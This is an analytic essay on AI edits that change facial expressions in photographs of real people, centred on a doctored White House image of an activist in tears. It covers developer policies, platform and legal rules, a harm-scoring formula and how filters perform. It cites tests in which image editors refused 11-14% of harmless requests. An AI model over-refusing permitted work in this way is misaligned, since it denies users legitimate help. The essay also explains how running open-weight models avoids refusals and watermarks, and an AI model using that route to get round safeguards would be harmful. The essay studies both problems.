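The effect of a label is harder to predict, because an expression isn't a claim that a viewer can simply reject. Warnings partly work, which fits the prediction that a label weakens viewers' inferences, such as "she is crying because she is guilty", more than their first impressions. The result for angry faces also fits, though it comes from 30 people who were asked only about the expression.

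A label might or might not weaken the effect of fake tears. Tears are a negative expression, like anger, but Eiserbeck and colleagues think the effect of anger persists because anger signals a threat, and a weeping person isn't threatening. Viewers might therefore discount fake tears, as they slightly discounted fake smiles. They would then feel somewhat less sympathy and less contempt for the person shown.

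A correction of an edited expression, unlike a correction of an invented confession, can show what really happened. If discredited information persists because nothing replaces it, showing the calm photograph of Levy Armstrong should undo more of the edit's effect than the words "altered with AI" could. The experiments described here tested warnings and written corrections, so how much the original photograph adds has yet to be measured.

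## What do developers' rules, platforms and laws say about expression edits?

Labels and corrections usually undo only part of the damage, so it matters whether anyone stops a hostile edit before people see it. The company that makes the editing tool can refuse to make the edit, the platform can label or remove the post, and a court can order the publisher to pay damages. Most of the rules they apply were written in response to scandals over fake nudes, scams and elections. The White House's edited picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears involved none of these, so whether a rule covers it usually depends on a broad word such as "misleading" or "defamatory".

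### What the makers of image editors forbid

OpenAI has one of the clearest rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026), current since 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The clause isn't limited to edits involving nudity, money or votes. The crying picture plainly breaks it, and read literally, it also forbids adding a smile to an uncle's face in a reunion photograph without asking him. The company's earlier guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), went further and barred any edit to a picture of a real person without their explicit consent. Few users can have followed that, so the company has to choose which breaches to act on.

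Google's rules fit a crying edit less well. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids non-consensual intimate imagery, harassment, impersonation, fraud and misleading claims about democratic processes. A hostile edit could count as harassment or as one of the "other deceptive actions" listed beside fraud, but no clause deals with altering a picture of a real person. The *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which describe what the app should not produce, cover false content only if it could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. An edit that harms only someone's reputation would have to count as bullying or a malicious attack.

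xAI, the maker of Grok, now operates as SpaceXSI. The acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026) forbids undressing real people in images, but also depicting anyone "in a defamatory manner or portraying them in a false light". On paper that covers a hostile edit well. In practice, the company's best-known restriction concerns clothing. On 14 January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children, it stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The White House posted its picture eight days later, and when The New York Times tried the same edit, Grok made it.

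Black Forest Labs, a German company that lets people download some of its FLUX models and run them on their own computers, has the strictest wording. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) forbids realistic depictions of a real person in a "degrading" or "misleading" manner, among others, without that person's "verified, documented, and informed consent". The ban also covers modified versions of the models. Under the company's *Website and FLUX Terms of Service*, users also guarantee that they have the consent of anyone identifiable. But the company can't see what people do with downloaded models, so nobody monitors whether those users comply with the contract.

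Meta released its own image editor, Muse Image, in Meta AI, Instagram and WhatsApp on 7 July 2026 (Gonzales, 2026, *Meta's Muse Image Explained*). FindLaw warned that unless people changed their settings, pictures made from their Instagram photographs could appear in other users' stories. Black Forest Labs asks for documented consent, whereas Meta assumes permission unless people opt out. Of Meta's rules, those for posting on Facebook or Instagram apply most directly to a hostile edit.

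The table sets out the wording that best fits a hostile crying edit, including a clause from Adobe, whose tools many professional retouchers use.

| Developer | Closest rule | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use of a likeness without consent that could confuse authenticity | Whether the person consented, which the software can't see |
| Google | No harassment, insults or deceptive actions | Whether a tearful face is an insult |
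| SpaceXSI | No defamatory depiction or false light | Whether the edit meets legal tests that lawyers dispute |
| Black Forest Labs | No degrading or misleading depiction without documented consent | Who would notice a breach on a private computer |
| Adobe | No deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm | Whether a lost reputation is real-world harm |

The terms "degrading" and "defamatory" are a better fit for edits that add tears than for edits that remove them. If an editor makes a woman who wept while describing an assault look calm, she doesn't look degraded, but the edit can still harm her. The term "misleading" covers both kinds of edit, as does OpenAI's test of whether the picture could pass as authentic.

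### What the tools do when someone asks

For Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?*, a reporter asked several chatbots in January 2026 to edit an image of Levy Armstrong so that she appeared to be crying. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT made the edit. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused, and Claude's stated reason was that the edit could misrepresent someone. Grok was down. Claude's refusal means less than Copilot's because Anthropic had no image generator of its own at the time.

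This was an informal test of one request, and the companies have since replaced their models. But ChatGPT made the picture even though OpenAI's guidance had barred such edits six months earlier.

OpenAI has since described its filters in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). One classifier checks the request before the system makes an image, and a second model then checks the uploaded picture and the finished one. The company tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged that 685 of 3,112 images (22%) broke the rules, and the filters caught 658 of those (96%). In a slower mode, in which the model reasons before drawing, the grader judged that only 6.7% of images broke the rules, but the filters caught a smaller share of them (87.5%). In both modes, about 99% of attempts ended with no forbidden image reaching the user.

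Those figures combine violence, sexual content and every other category, so they don't show how often the filters would stop a crying edit. Such an edit is probably among the harder ones to catch, because a filter can recognise nudity from the finished picture alone, but a picture of a weeping woman breaks the rules only if she is real and didn't consent. The system card warns that the new model's realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, "including political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery", but the published results have no separate score for pictures of real people. They also measure only how many forbidden images the filters catch, not how many family photographs they would block by mistake.

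### Meta's rules since the Biden video

In October 2022 Joe Biden voted with his adult granddaughter and placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had told him to put it. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that looped the moment of contact, so that he seemed to be groping her, and called him a "sick pedophile". Another user complained, and the case reached the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts.

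In February 2024 the Board ruled that the clip could stay. Meta's rule on manipulated media then covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying words they had never said. Whoever looped the clip had not used AI, and had changed what Biden seemed to do, not what he seemed to say. The Board also thought the loop was too obvious to fool most people. But it called the rule incoherent and advised Meta to cover actions as well as words, whatever the technique, to define the harms it wanted to prevent, and to label misleading media instead of removing it. The old rule would not have covered the crying picture either, because it is a still image and Levy Armstrong says nothing in it.

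Meta began labelling a wider range of images, audio and video in May 2024 on the Oversight Board's recommendation, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. The label now reads "AI Info". Meta later moved it into a menu on pictures edited with AI but kept it visible on wholly generated images, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools*. Expression edits should have the more prominent label, because they mislead people by changing a photograph that is otherwise real.

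The label also depends on data that the editing tool writes into the file. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) explains that Meta can detect such data automatically only in still images. For video and audio, Meta relies on users to disclose what they have altered. Its policy requires them to do so for realistic video and audio, but not for photographs. Someone can therefore strip the data from an edited photograph, for example by taking a screenshot, and post it without a label and without breaking the disclosure rule.

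Meta reserves a stronger "High Risk" label for altered media that create a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on a matter of public importance. An altered picture of a protester's arrest might qualify, but one of a weeping schoolteacher posted in a parents' group would not. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the label, and cases seldom reach them. In an earlier case, the Oversight Board decided that Meta was right to leave up an altered video but should have labelled it High Risk.

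The Israel-Iran decision, from March 2026, concerned a fake video of a ruined Haifa that drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times in total, but no one at Meta reviewed it until the Board took the case. An automated system had sent it to outside fact-checkers, who did not review it. Meta's policy teams then decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter. In the United States, a hostile edit would not go to fact-checkers at all, because Meta announced the end of that programme there in January 2025 and turned to notes written by users.

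The Board asked for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content and far more frequent High Risk labels. On 8 May, Meta rejected the separate rules and said it was assessing whether more frequent labels were feasible. Khaled Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, notes that a few of the Board's earlier recommendations have been under such assessment for more than two years. Mansour is the Board's co-chair, so he has an interest in Meta following its recommendations, but these delays suggest that the labels may not change soon.

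### X's rule

The White House posted its picture on X, whose rule on manipulated media is broader than Meta's old one. X's *Authenticity* (2025) forbids sharing deceptively altered media as authentic if the alteration fundamentally changes their meaning and the media could cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. X may delete such posts, limit their reach or suspend the account. It may do nothing if it can't reliably tell whether a picture is altered.

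The crying picture seems to meet this test. The tears changed the meaning of the photograph, the arrest was a public issue, and X could easily have confirmed the alteration because the original was already on the site. The White House could reply that it was sharing a joke. X allows altered media if the person sharing it isn't being deceptive. An edit of someone unknown to the public would have to count as "serious harm" to break the rule, which doesn't define the term.

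In March 2026, X tightened its policy in response to a scandal over AI-generated war footage. 404 Media reports that the company would temporarily stop paying accounts that posted such footage without a label. The change did not help people in edited photographs from other settings.

### Disclosure and likeness laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a general rule. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition covers small edits, such as added tears, as well as faked speeches. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is artificial, whatever its subject.

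The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. It also requires makers of AI tools to put machine-readable marks in their output, unless the tool only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the input or its meaning. Adding tears changes an image's meaning a good deal even though it alters few pixels, so this exception should not cover expression edits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving tools already on the market more time to add the marks, and in December it published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling.

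The duty to disclose doesn't apply to people who make a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons, which probably describes many of those who would edit a picture of a neighbour or former partner. Satire needs only a discreet notice. A campaign could publish an edited image of an opponent weeping and still comply with the Act by labelling it. The outright bans again depend on nudity. Black Forest Labs' summary of them for European customers includes systems that make sexual images of people without consent, but no equivalent for other humiliating pictures.

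In 2025, Denmark's government proposed changing copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. This would help a person shown in a hostile edit, who wouldn't have to prove a sexual motive, a lost election or a damaged reputation. It is less clear how much of a picture must be artificial before it counts as an imitation. A court could easily decide that a photograph of a real arrest with only the expression changed is still a photograph of the person, not an imitation.

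The United States has no general equivalent. The 2025 Take It Down Act covers only intimate images, and NOTUS reported in January 2026 that no federal law dealt with other altered pictures shared without consent. More than twenty states restrict deepfakes in elections, typically those that show a candidate in the weeks before a vote. Minnesota's law covers faked conduct as well as speech, so fake sobbing would probably count. But Levy Armstrong was not a candidate, and the law applies only to deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate or influence an election, and only close to a nominating convention or once voting has begun. Such laws are also open to legal challenge because they restrict political speech, and a federal judge struck down one of California's in August 2025.

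### Suing over a false expression

Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, called the picture "outrageous defamation". Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Gizmodo what Levy Armstrong would have to prove and wasn't sure she would win.

She would first have to show a false statement of fact. Courts normally treat a photograph as a statement of fact, but the government could argue that the picture was a parody or so obviously fake that nobody believed it. Goldman considers this argument sophistry but thinks it might succeed. The government's official answer called the picture a meme, which would help its case.

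She would then have to show harm to her reputation, which Goldman thinks is difficult because people expect someone under arrest to cry. The experiments on tears would also help the government, since they found little loss of perceived competence on average. Her lawyers could answer that the edit did far more than add tears, that a caption accused her of orchestrating riots, and that the effect varies a lot from face to face. A complainant whose tears an editor had removed might find harm easier to show, because she could argue that the picture makes her look like a liar.

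Finally, a court would probably treat her as a public figure, so she would need to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. This is normally the hardest part to prove, but someone who fakes a photograph and presents it as real presumably knows it is false.

The tort of false light, which many states recognise, seems a better match. It covers publicity that gives a false impression of a person in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and the person needn't show that anyone thinks less of them. But the Supreme Court of Minnesota, where the arrest took place, declined to recognise false light in 1998, so a claim under that state's law would fail. Grok's terms of use protect people better on this point.

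### When the publisher is a government

A newspaper that published the same picture could expect to defend it in court. But people can sue the US government for such wrongs only where Congress has allowed it, and the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes libel and slander claims. Suing the official who made or posted the picture probably wouldn't help either, because if the official was acting within the job, the government becomes the defendant and the claim fails for the same reason.

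The EU's AI Act also lifts the disclosure duty where the law authorises using AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, and it lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine public bodies. A ministry that posts a doctored arrest photograph for publicity would find it hard to claim the crime exemption, but it would face little penalty if its state exempts ministries from fines.

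The picture may matter more in the criminal case against Levy Armstrong. Prosecutors had indicted her and eight others over the church protest, and her lawyer cited the picture in court filings, according to The Gentle Light's *Civil rights lawyer says White House posted doctored photo of her*. A defence lawyer can use such a picture to argue that the government is acting out of spite or prejudicing future jurors. That argument doesn't require proof that the tears damaged her reputation, and immunity from libel claims doesn't defeat it.

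### What voters object to

Goldman told Gizmodo that voters traditionally remedy official falsehoods by punishing the politicians responsible, and that this model has "clearly broken down". An experiment from the 2024 presidential campaign supports him. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports three preregistered studies with more than 7,600 Americans. It divides campaigns' uses of AI into running the campaign (such as drafting text), reaching voters (such as tailoring messages) and deception (such as fake video or audio that misrepresents an opponent). A hostile edit of a politician's face belongs in the deception group.

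In the first study, 1,199 people judged examples of each type of AI use. They disliked all of them, but were most critical of the deceptive ones, which they saw as violating the norms of politics. In the third study, 4,451 Republicans, Democrats and independents either learned that one of the parties had used AI deceptively or received no information. The news did not significantly lower opinions of the party responsible, among its supporters or its opponents. It did increase support for strict regulation of AI, including a ban on developing it, so people seem to have blamed the technology more than the party.

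Opinions of the two main American parties are hard to shift with one piece of news, so an individual candidate might face a stronger backlash, especially in a primary. The researchers also told participants about the deception, while most voters who scroll past a picture of a weeping opponent may never learn that anyone altered it. Campaigns seem to see little risk. NOTUS reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee defended its 2025 deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

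## How should developers rank expression edits by harm?

OpenAI's rule on likenesses covers both a smile added to a family photograph and the White House's crying picture, so the company needs a way to decide which expression edits do the most harm. Existing scales of harm include most of the relevant considerations, but their makers mainly had worse things in mind than a changed expression, and none of the scales ranks expression edits.

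### What existing scales offer

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts in fields such as content moderation, and had them sort 20 kinds of harmful content by severity. They concluded that online content can do physical, emotional, financial or relational harm (damage to someone's reputation or relationships). Participants judged severity partly by what the person responsible intended, how much choice the target had, how many people the content affected and how vulnerable the target was.

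These considerations apply easily to hostile edits, which cause relational harm. But none of the 20 categories was an altered picture of a real person. The closest were bullying, which the team grouped under targeted attacks on an individual, and misinformation, which it grouped under scams and political attacks. Participants tended to excuse well-meaning people when the likely harm was mild, and to care more about the result when the harm was severe. That is a reason to be lenient with edits to family photographs, and to give less weight to the White House's description of its picture as a meme.

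Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content. Participants said what fine they would impose for posting each kind and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could name any amount, so their answers could show that one kind was many times worse than another. By this measure, Americans rated sexual exploitation of children about 15 times as severe as clickbait, but only 1.9 times as severe on a five-point scale of how upsetting each was. Severity rose roughly exponentially up each country's ranking, and in the United States, content ranked ten places higher was rated about a third more severe.

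The countries agreed about the most severe and the mildest content but disagreed about the middle, where most expression edits probably belong. Turkish participants, for example, saw harassment as relatively severe, while Egyptians saw it as relatively mild. A single worldwide ranking of expression edits will therefore suit some countries better than others.

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, sorted 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024 by the tactics people used. Their example of one tactic, "appropriated likeness", is an expression edit in which someone added smiles to photographs of Indian wrestlers whom police had detained during a protest. The smiles presumably made the protest look insincere, so an added smile can be as hostile as added tears. They linked the tactic to 20 cases, 12 of which were attempts to manipulate opinion.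 They didn't grade cases by severity, though they gave sexual images their own categories because these are especially damaging. News reports also probably miss most edits that hurt someone unknown to the public.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes defamation with AI as fake content that shows a person in "compromising activities", such as sexual activity or drug use. Crying is hardly a compromising activity, so a developer who worked from those examples might not think of crying edits.

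Anthropic has published a more general framework that, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*, covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm and harm to individual autonomy, and weighs each by factors such as likelihood, scale and duration. Damage to a person's reputation would have to fall under one of these categories. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the models should consider how probable harm is given the plausible reasons for a request, how much difference their help makes, how severe and reversible the harm would be, and how many people it would affect. These are sensible questions for an image editor too, but the answers depend on what expression edits do to people.

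### Eight factors

To combine these considerations with the experiments on tears, smiles and anger, a developer could give each edit 0, 1 or 2 points on eight factors.

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person pictured wants the edit | They probably wouldn't mind | They would probably object, or can't consent |
| Identifiability | Nobody could recognise them | People who know them could | The post names them, or they are famous |
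| Presentation as a record | Obviously a drawing or a joke | Realistic, but labelled or in a setting where people expect touch-ups | Shown as what really happened |
| Direction of the change | Flattering or neutral | Mixed | Harms them in the respect that matters |
| Decision viewers face | None | Indirect or distant | A verdict, a vote, a job or a gift of aid |
| Reach | A handful of people | Hundreds or thousands | Hundreds of thousands or more |
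| Reversibility | Nothing false to correct, or easy to correct | The real picture exists, but many viewers won't see it | No other picture exists, or the decision comes first |
| Fit with a group stereotype | None | Possible | Clear |

Developers can judge most ordinary expression edits by whether the person pictured consented. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a study of image-editing methods, recommends requiring explicit consent for portrait edits of identifiable people. But consent protects only the person pictured. Someone who adds tears to her own photograph to raise money for an invented illness harms the donors, and rules against fraud address that harm better than a ranking based on harm to the person pictured.

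Whether an edit improves or worsens how people judge someone depends on the setting as well as the expression. Tears can make an office manager look less capable but a complainant more honest, and a smile that suits a holiday photograph would make people judge the wrestlers less favorably.

Whether an edit fits a stereotype matters for two reasons. Viewers may more readily believe a picture that confirms a prejudice, though the experiments on race and gender give only mixed support for this. Such a picture also affects how people see the rest of the group, which makes it more harmful even if viewers believe it no more readily than any other.

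Adding up the points gives a poor ranking. A newspaper cartoon of a weeping politician would get 10 points out of 16 because it mocks a famous person without his consent, reaches a large audience and may influence votes. That is not far below the 13 for adding tears to a real child in a charity appeal, even though nobody who sees the cartoon thinks the politician cried.

It works better to multiply the points for consent, identifiability and presentation, because a zero on any of them removes most of the harm that comes from misleading people about the person. The other five factors affect how large that harm is, so the developer can add them together first:

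score = consent × identifiability × presentation × (direction + decision + reach + reversibility + stereotype)

The score runs from 0 to 80. Multiplying also spreads the worst cases far apart, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that people see the worst content as many times more severe than the mildest.

### Six cases

The table applies the formula to six edits. The own-smile edit is for a social media profile, and the group photograph goes online for a few hundred friends. The appeal is national. A supporter of the accused man posts the complainant's picture locally without her name, and the activist's case is based on the White House's edit.

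| Edit | Consent | Identifiability | Presentation | Direction | Decision | Reach | Reversibility | Stereotype | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening one's own smile | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled cartoon of a weeping politician | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixing a friend's expression in a group photo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tears added to a real child in an appeal | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
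| Distress removed from a complainant's image | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Tears added to an arrested activist, published as fact | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 64 |

The friend's score is slightly above zero because the friend might object. Someone who looked solemn at a party a week after a funeral may not want a grin added to the only photograph of the evening. Asking the friend would show whether they object.

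The child's case is difficult because the edit probably brings in money, some of which may help the child. But a child can't give meaningful consent, donors are deciding where to send aid based on a false picture, and the tears repeat an image of poor people as helpless. The child may also grow up to find the photograph still circulating. A parent's permission would address some of these problems, but donors would still be misled.

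The complainant's edit gets the maximum score for stereotype because it exploits the belief that a real victim weeps. It also gets the maximum for reversibility, since there may be no other photograph of the moment, and a potential witness may decide not to come forward before anyone corrects the image. The total probably understates the harm to her. The post doesn't name her, so only people who know her will recognise her, but they include her neighbours and her employer, whose opinions affect her most. If the post named her, the edit would score 72, above the activist's.

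The activist's picture loses a point on reversibility because the calm original was already public, and another on decision because few viewers will serve on her jury. People could disagree about which of the two women is wronged more. Participants in the study by Scheuerman and colleagues also disagreed about whether public or private harm was worse, so a developer should treat both edits as among the most serious.

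These points are judgements, and another person might give a case one more or one fewer. The order is fairly stable, however. Doubling the weight of any one of the five factors in brackets leaves it unchanged, except that doubling reach ties the child with the complainant.

### What a small effect does to a large audience

The formula gives reach at most two points, although the White House's picture drew millions of views and a photograph in a parents' group may draw 50. Some arithmetic shows why reach matters and why the formula should cap its score.

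An edit that lowers ratings of a person by 0.2 raises the share of viewers who rate her below the old average from 50% to 58%. In an audience of a million, that is about 79,000 more people. Even an effect of 0.07, the average drop in perceived competence in the larger test with 20 faces, would add about 28,000. In an office of 50 people, an effect of 0.2 would add four.

Reach should not count in proportion to audience size, because it would then outweigh every other factor and no edit of an unknown person would rank as serious. An edit seen by only four people in an office could still do serious harm if one of them is the manager of the person shown.

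The effect also depends on the decision viewers face. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who seem at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is about 6.7% of them. If an edit lowers the average impression of one group by 0.2 standard deviations, only about 4.5% of that group will qualify. The group loses a third of its interviews, even though the edit changes the outcome for only about 2 in 100 of its applicants.

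These figures illustrate how small effects add up, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured how a real hostile edit affected the people who saw it. The 0.2 is an assumption, and the true figure probably varies widely from face to face. The calculation also assumes that every viewer's opinion shifts by the same amount, whereas supporters may feel sorry for the person while opponents laugh. Most of the people who cross the average were already close to it, so their opinion hardly changes and they may never act on it.

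### Retouching without a new expression

An October 2026 hiring experiment suggests that some edits to faces have almost no effect on viewers' judgments. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 570 American adults rated applicants for a customer service job. Each participant saw eight applicants with ordinary photographs, the same eight with retouched photographs, or eight with attractive AI-generated faces. The written qualifications were the same for all three groups. The retouching smoothed and brightened the skin as much as a one-tap setting in Facetune, a popular photo app.

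The retouching made no detectable difference. Participants would have interviewed 82.5% of the applicants with ordinary photographs and 82.7% of those with retouched ones, and they rated the two groups equally hireable and trustworthy. A difference of 0.2 points on the seven-point scale would probably have shown up, because the comparison between generated and ordinary faces had a margin of error of about 0.13 points and the retouched group was the same size.

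The retouching in Alvero and colleagues' study did not change anyone's expression, face shape or eyes. Lippmann's experiment with French politicians found that adding a smile made people more willing to vote for a candidate, and Talamas and colleagues found that slightly changing the eyelids or the curve of the mouth affected how intelligent someone looked. Developers therefore have some reason to treat skin smoothing as harmless to viewers' judgments and to assume that changes to the mouth or eyes can affect them. The evidence for this distinction is limited, because Alvero and colleagues tested only eight faces and one job and did not check whether people could see the retouching.

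The experiment also showed a harm to people outside the picture. Participants who had seen the attractive AI-generated faces would have interviewed 72.5% of a set of real applicants, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen ordinary faces. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The ranking leaves out this kind of harm because it covers only edits that change how viewers see the person shown.

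### Objections

Some people will object that the ranking gives too much weight to what viewers think. Falsely showing a person in a humiliating state wrongs her even if no viewer is deceived, a wrong called dignitary harm. If that is what matters, it is irrelevant whether tears lower perceived competence by 0.07 or 0.4. Viewers who know a picture is fake may also still mistreat the person in it. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that women were more likely to be blamed and socially punished over deepfakes, even when people knew the content was fake. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that identifying intimate images as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm.

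This objection is largely right, though the social penalty for fake tears is probably milder than for fake nudity. The formula partly accounts for it, since it counts consent and direction without requiring any measured effect. But a label that everyone believed would lower the presentation score, and so the total, while the humiliation remained. The ranking should therefore always count a realistic picture that degrades an identifiable person without consent as at least serious, even if it is labelled. The cartoon can stay near the bottom, because a drawing comments on a politician without putting a false expression on a photograph of him.

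Another problem is that an image editor receives only a photograph and a written instruction. It has no information about how people will use the picture, including the caption and the audience, or whether the person shown consented. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) write in *VETO* that even harmless instructions can become harmful when someone applies them to a particular person.

But the editor can see the image as well as the instruction. Handcuffs, a courtroom, a row of microphones or a charity's logo suggest that the picture records a real event, and a developer could also check whether the photograph matches one published by news agencies. The editor then has to consider everyone who might plausibly send that request, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. Most people who want a smile added to a beach photograph surely mean well, but it is much harder to think of innocent reasons for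 editing a realistic picture of a real woman in handcuffs so that she appears to be sobbing.

Current filters don't seem to work this way. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four image editing systems on 5,940 pairs of pictures and instructions. A Gemini model refused 87% of openly harmful instructions and a GPT model refused 82%, with almost no difference between harmful and harmless pictures. When the picture was harmful but the instruction was neutral, they refused less than a quarter. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time and allowed another in a third of cases, although an automated check had rated the two equally risky. The team suspects that certain words trigger the refusals. "Make her cry" contains no such word, so a filter that relies on wording would probably miss most hostile edits. The team did not test changes of expression, and both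 companies have since released newer models.

People who make satire or just want a nicer family picture might object that filters would block their requests because of other people's misconduct, and the same tests support that objection. Gemini blocked 14.0% of harmless requests and GPT blocked 11.5%, including requests to blur sensitive parts of a harmful picture. On ordinary photographs unrelated to any sensitive subject, Gemini blocked 3.6% and GPT 0.7%. Even these lower rates matter because hostile requests are probably rare. If one in a thousand requests to change someone's expression were hostile, a filter that blocked 3.6% of the others would block about 36 harmless requests for every hostile one it received.

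This is a strong argument against refusing expression edits in general, and a reason to refuse them only in the few settings where the score is high. Satire needs little protection beyond that, since someone who wants to mock a politician can ask for a drawing. A satirist who insists on photorealistic tears does lose something, but a picture that viewers could take for news misleads some of them whatever its maker intended.

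Developers of editing tools are responsible for what their tools add to an image, not for the unflattering frames that newspapers already publish without anyone's permission. A real grimace may harm the person pictured as much as a fake one, but it shows an expression the person actually made.

The hardest objection to answer concerns open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Yang and colleagues found that a locally run version of Alibaba's Qwen editor refused none of their requests, including the openly harmful ones. Grebe and colleagues point out that running such a model also avoids any watermark a hosted service would add. A government or a well-organised campaign can easily do this, so refusals by hosted tools would probably not prevent another picture like the White House's.

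Refusals probably do more to stop people who act on impulse than people who plan. A teenager angry with a classmate, or a man angry with a former partner, is more likely to open an app than to install a large model. It is unknown how many would give up after a refusal. If most switched to another tool, refusing would achieve little except to keep the developer from taking part.

Grebe and colleagues offer a defence that doesn't depend on the developer. Before a photograph's owner shares it, their software makes tiny changes that disrupt the part of an editor that copies details from the original. On one open-weight editor, FLUX.2, human raters judged 89% of edits within the original scene successful for unprotected photographs and under 1% for protected ones. On another, FIBO-Edit, the figure fell from 86% to 13%. The tests covered many kinds of edits, not specifically expressions. The team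 tailored the protection to each editor, so someone might get around it by using a different one.

The protection also has to be in place before the photograph is public. It could help someone who posts her own portraits, but it would not have helped Levy Armstrong, because the homeland security secretary published the photograph that the White House altered.

### Refuse, ask, mark or allow

A developer can respond to a request in four ways, and can combine some of them.

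| Response | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Flattering or neutral edits in ordinary settings, and obvious drawings | Lets through a friendly-sounding edit with a hostile purpose |
| Mark | Every realistic expression edit that the tool makes | Others can strip the mark, and viewers may keep the impression |
| Ask | Unclear cases, such as a smile added to a stranger | A hostile user can lie |
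| Refuse | Realistic edits that degrade an identifiable person, or that change evidence of a real event | Blocks some innocent users, and others will find another tool |

Marking places almost no burden on ordinary users, so it makes sense even for edits that the developer allows. A mark would be more useful if it recorded that the tool had changed a facial expression. Ideally the file would also keep a copy of the original face for use in a correction. The copy could expose a private picture, so users would need to be able to remove it without removing the mark.

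Asking users whether the person in the image agreed to the edit is a weak defence against someone who already intends to misuse it, but it could remind well-meaning users to check with a friend first. It would also make a false answer a deliberate breach of the rules, which gives the company a clearer reason to close the account. Companies could test how many people abandon a request after being asked, which would help show whether the question is worth the annoyance.

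For the six cases, this means the tool should allow the brightened smile, the group photograph and the cartoon. It should refuse the activist's tears, because the instruction and the handcuffs reveal the purpose. It should also refuse to add tears to a real child when the picture is visibly part of an appeal, and the charity can use the real photograph instead. If the child appears in an ordinary snapshot, the tool won't know about the appeal, and probably the best it can do is ask what the picture is for.

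A tool is most likely to mishandle a picture of a complainant, because a filter that checks only for added distress would allow a request for "a calmer expression". If the photograph shows a woman crying in front of reporters or a courthouse, the tool should refuse to make her look composed, even though it would make the same change to a photograph of a crying bridesmaid.
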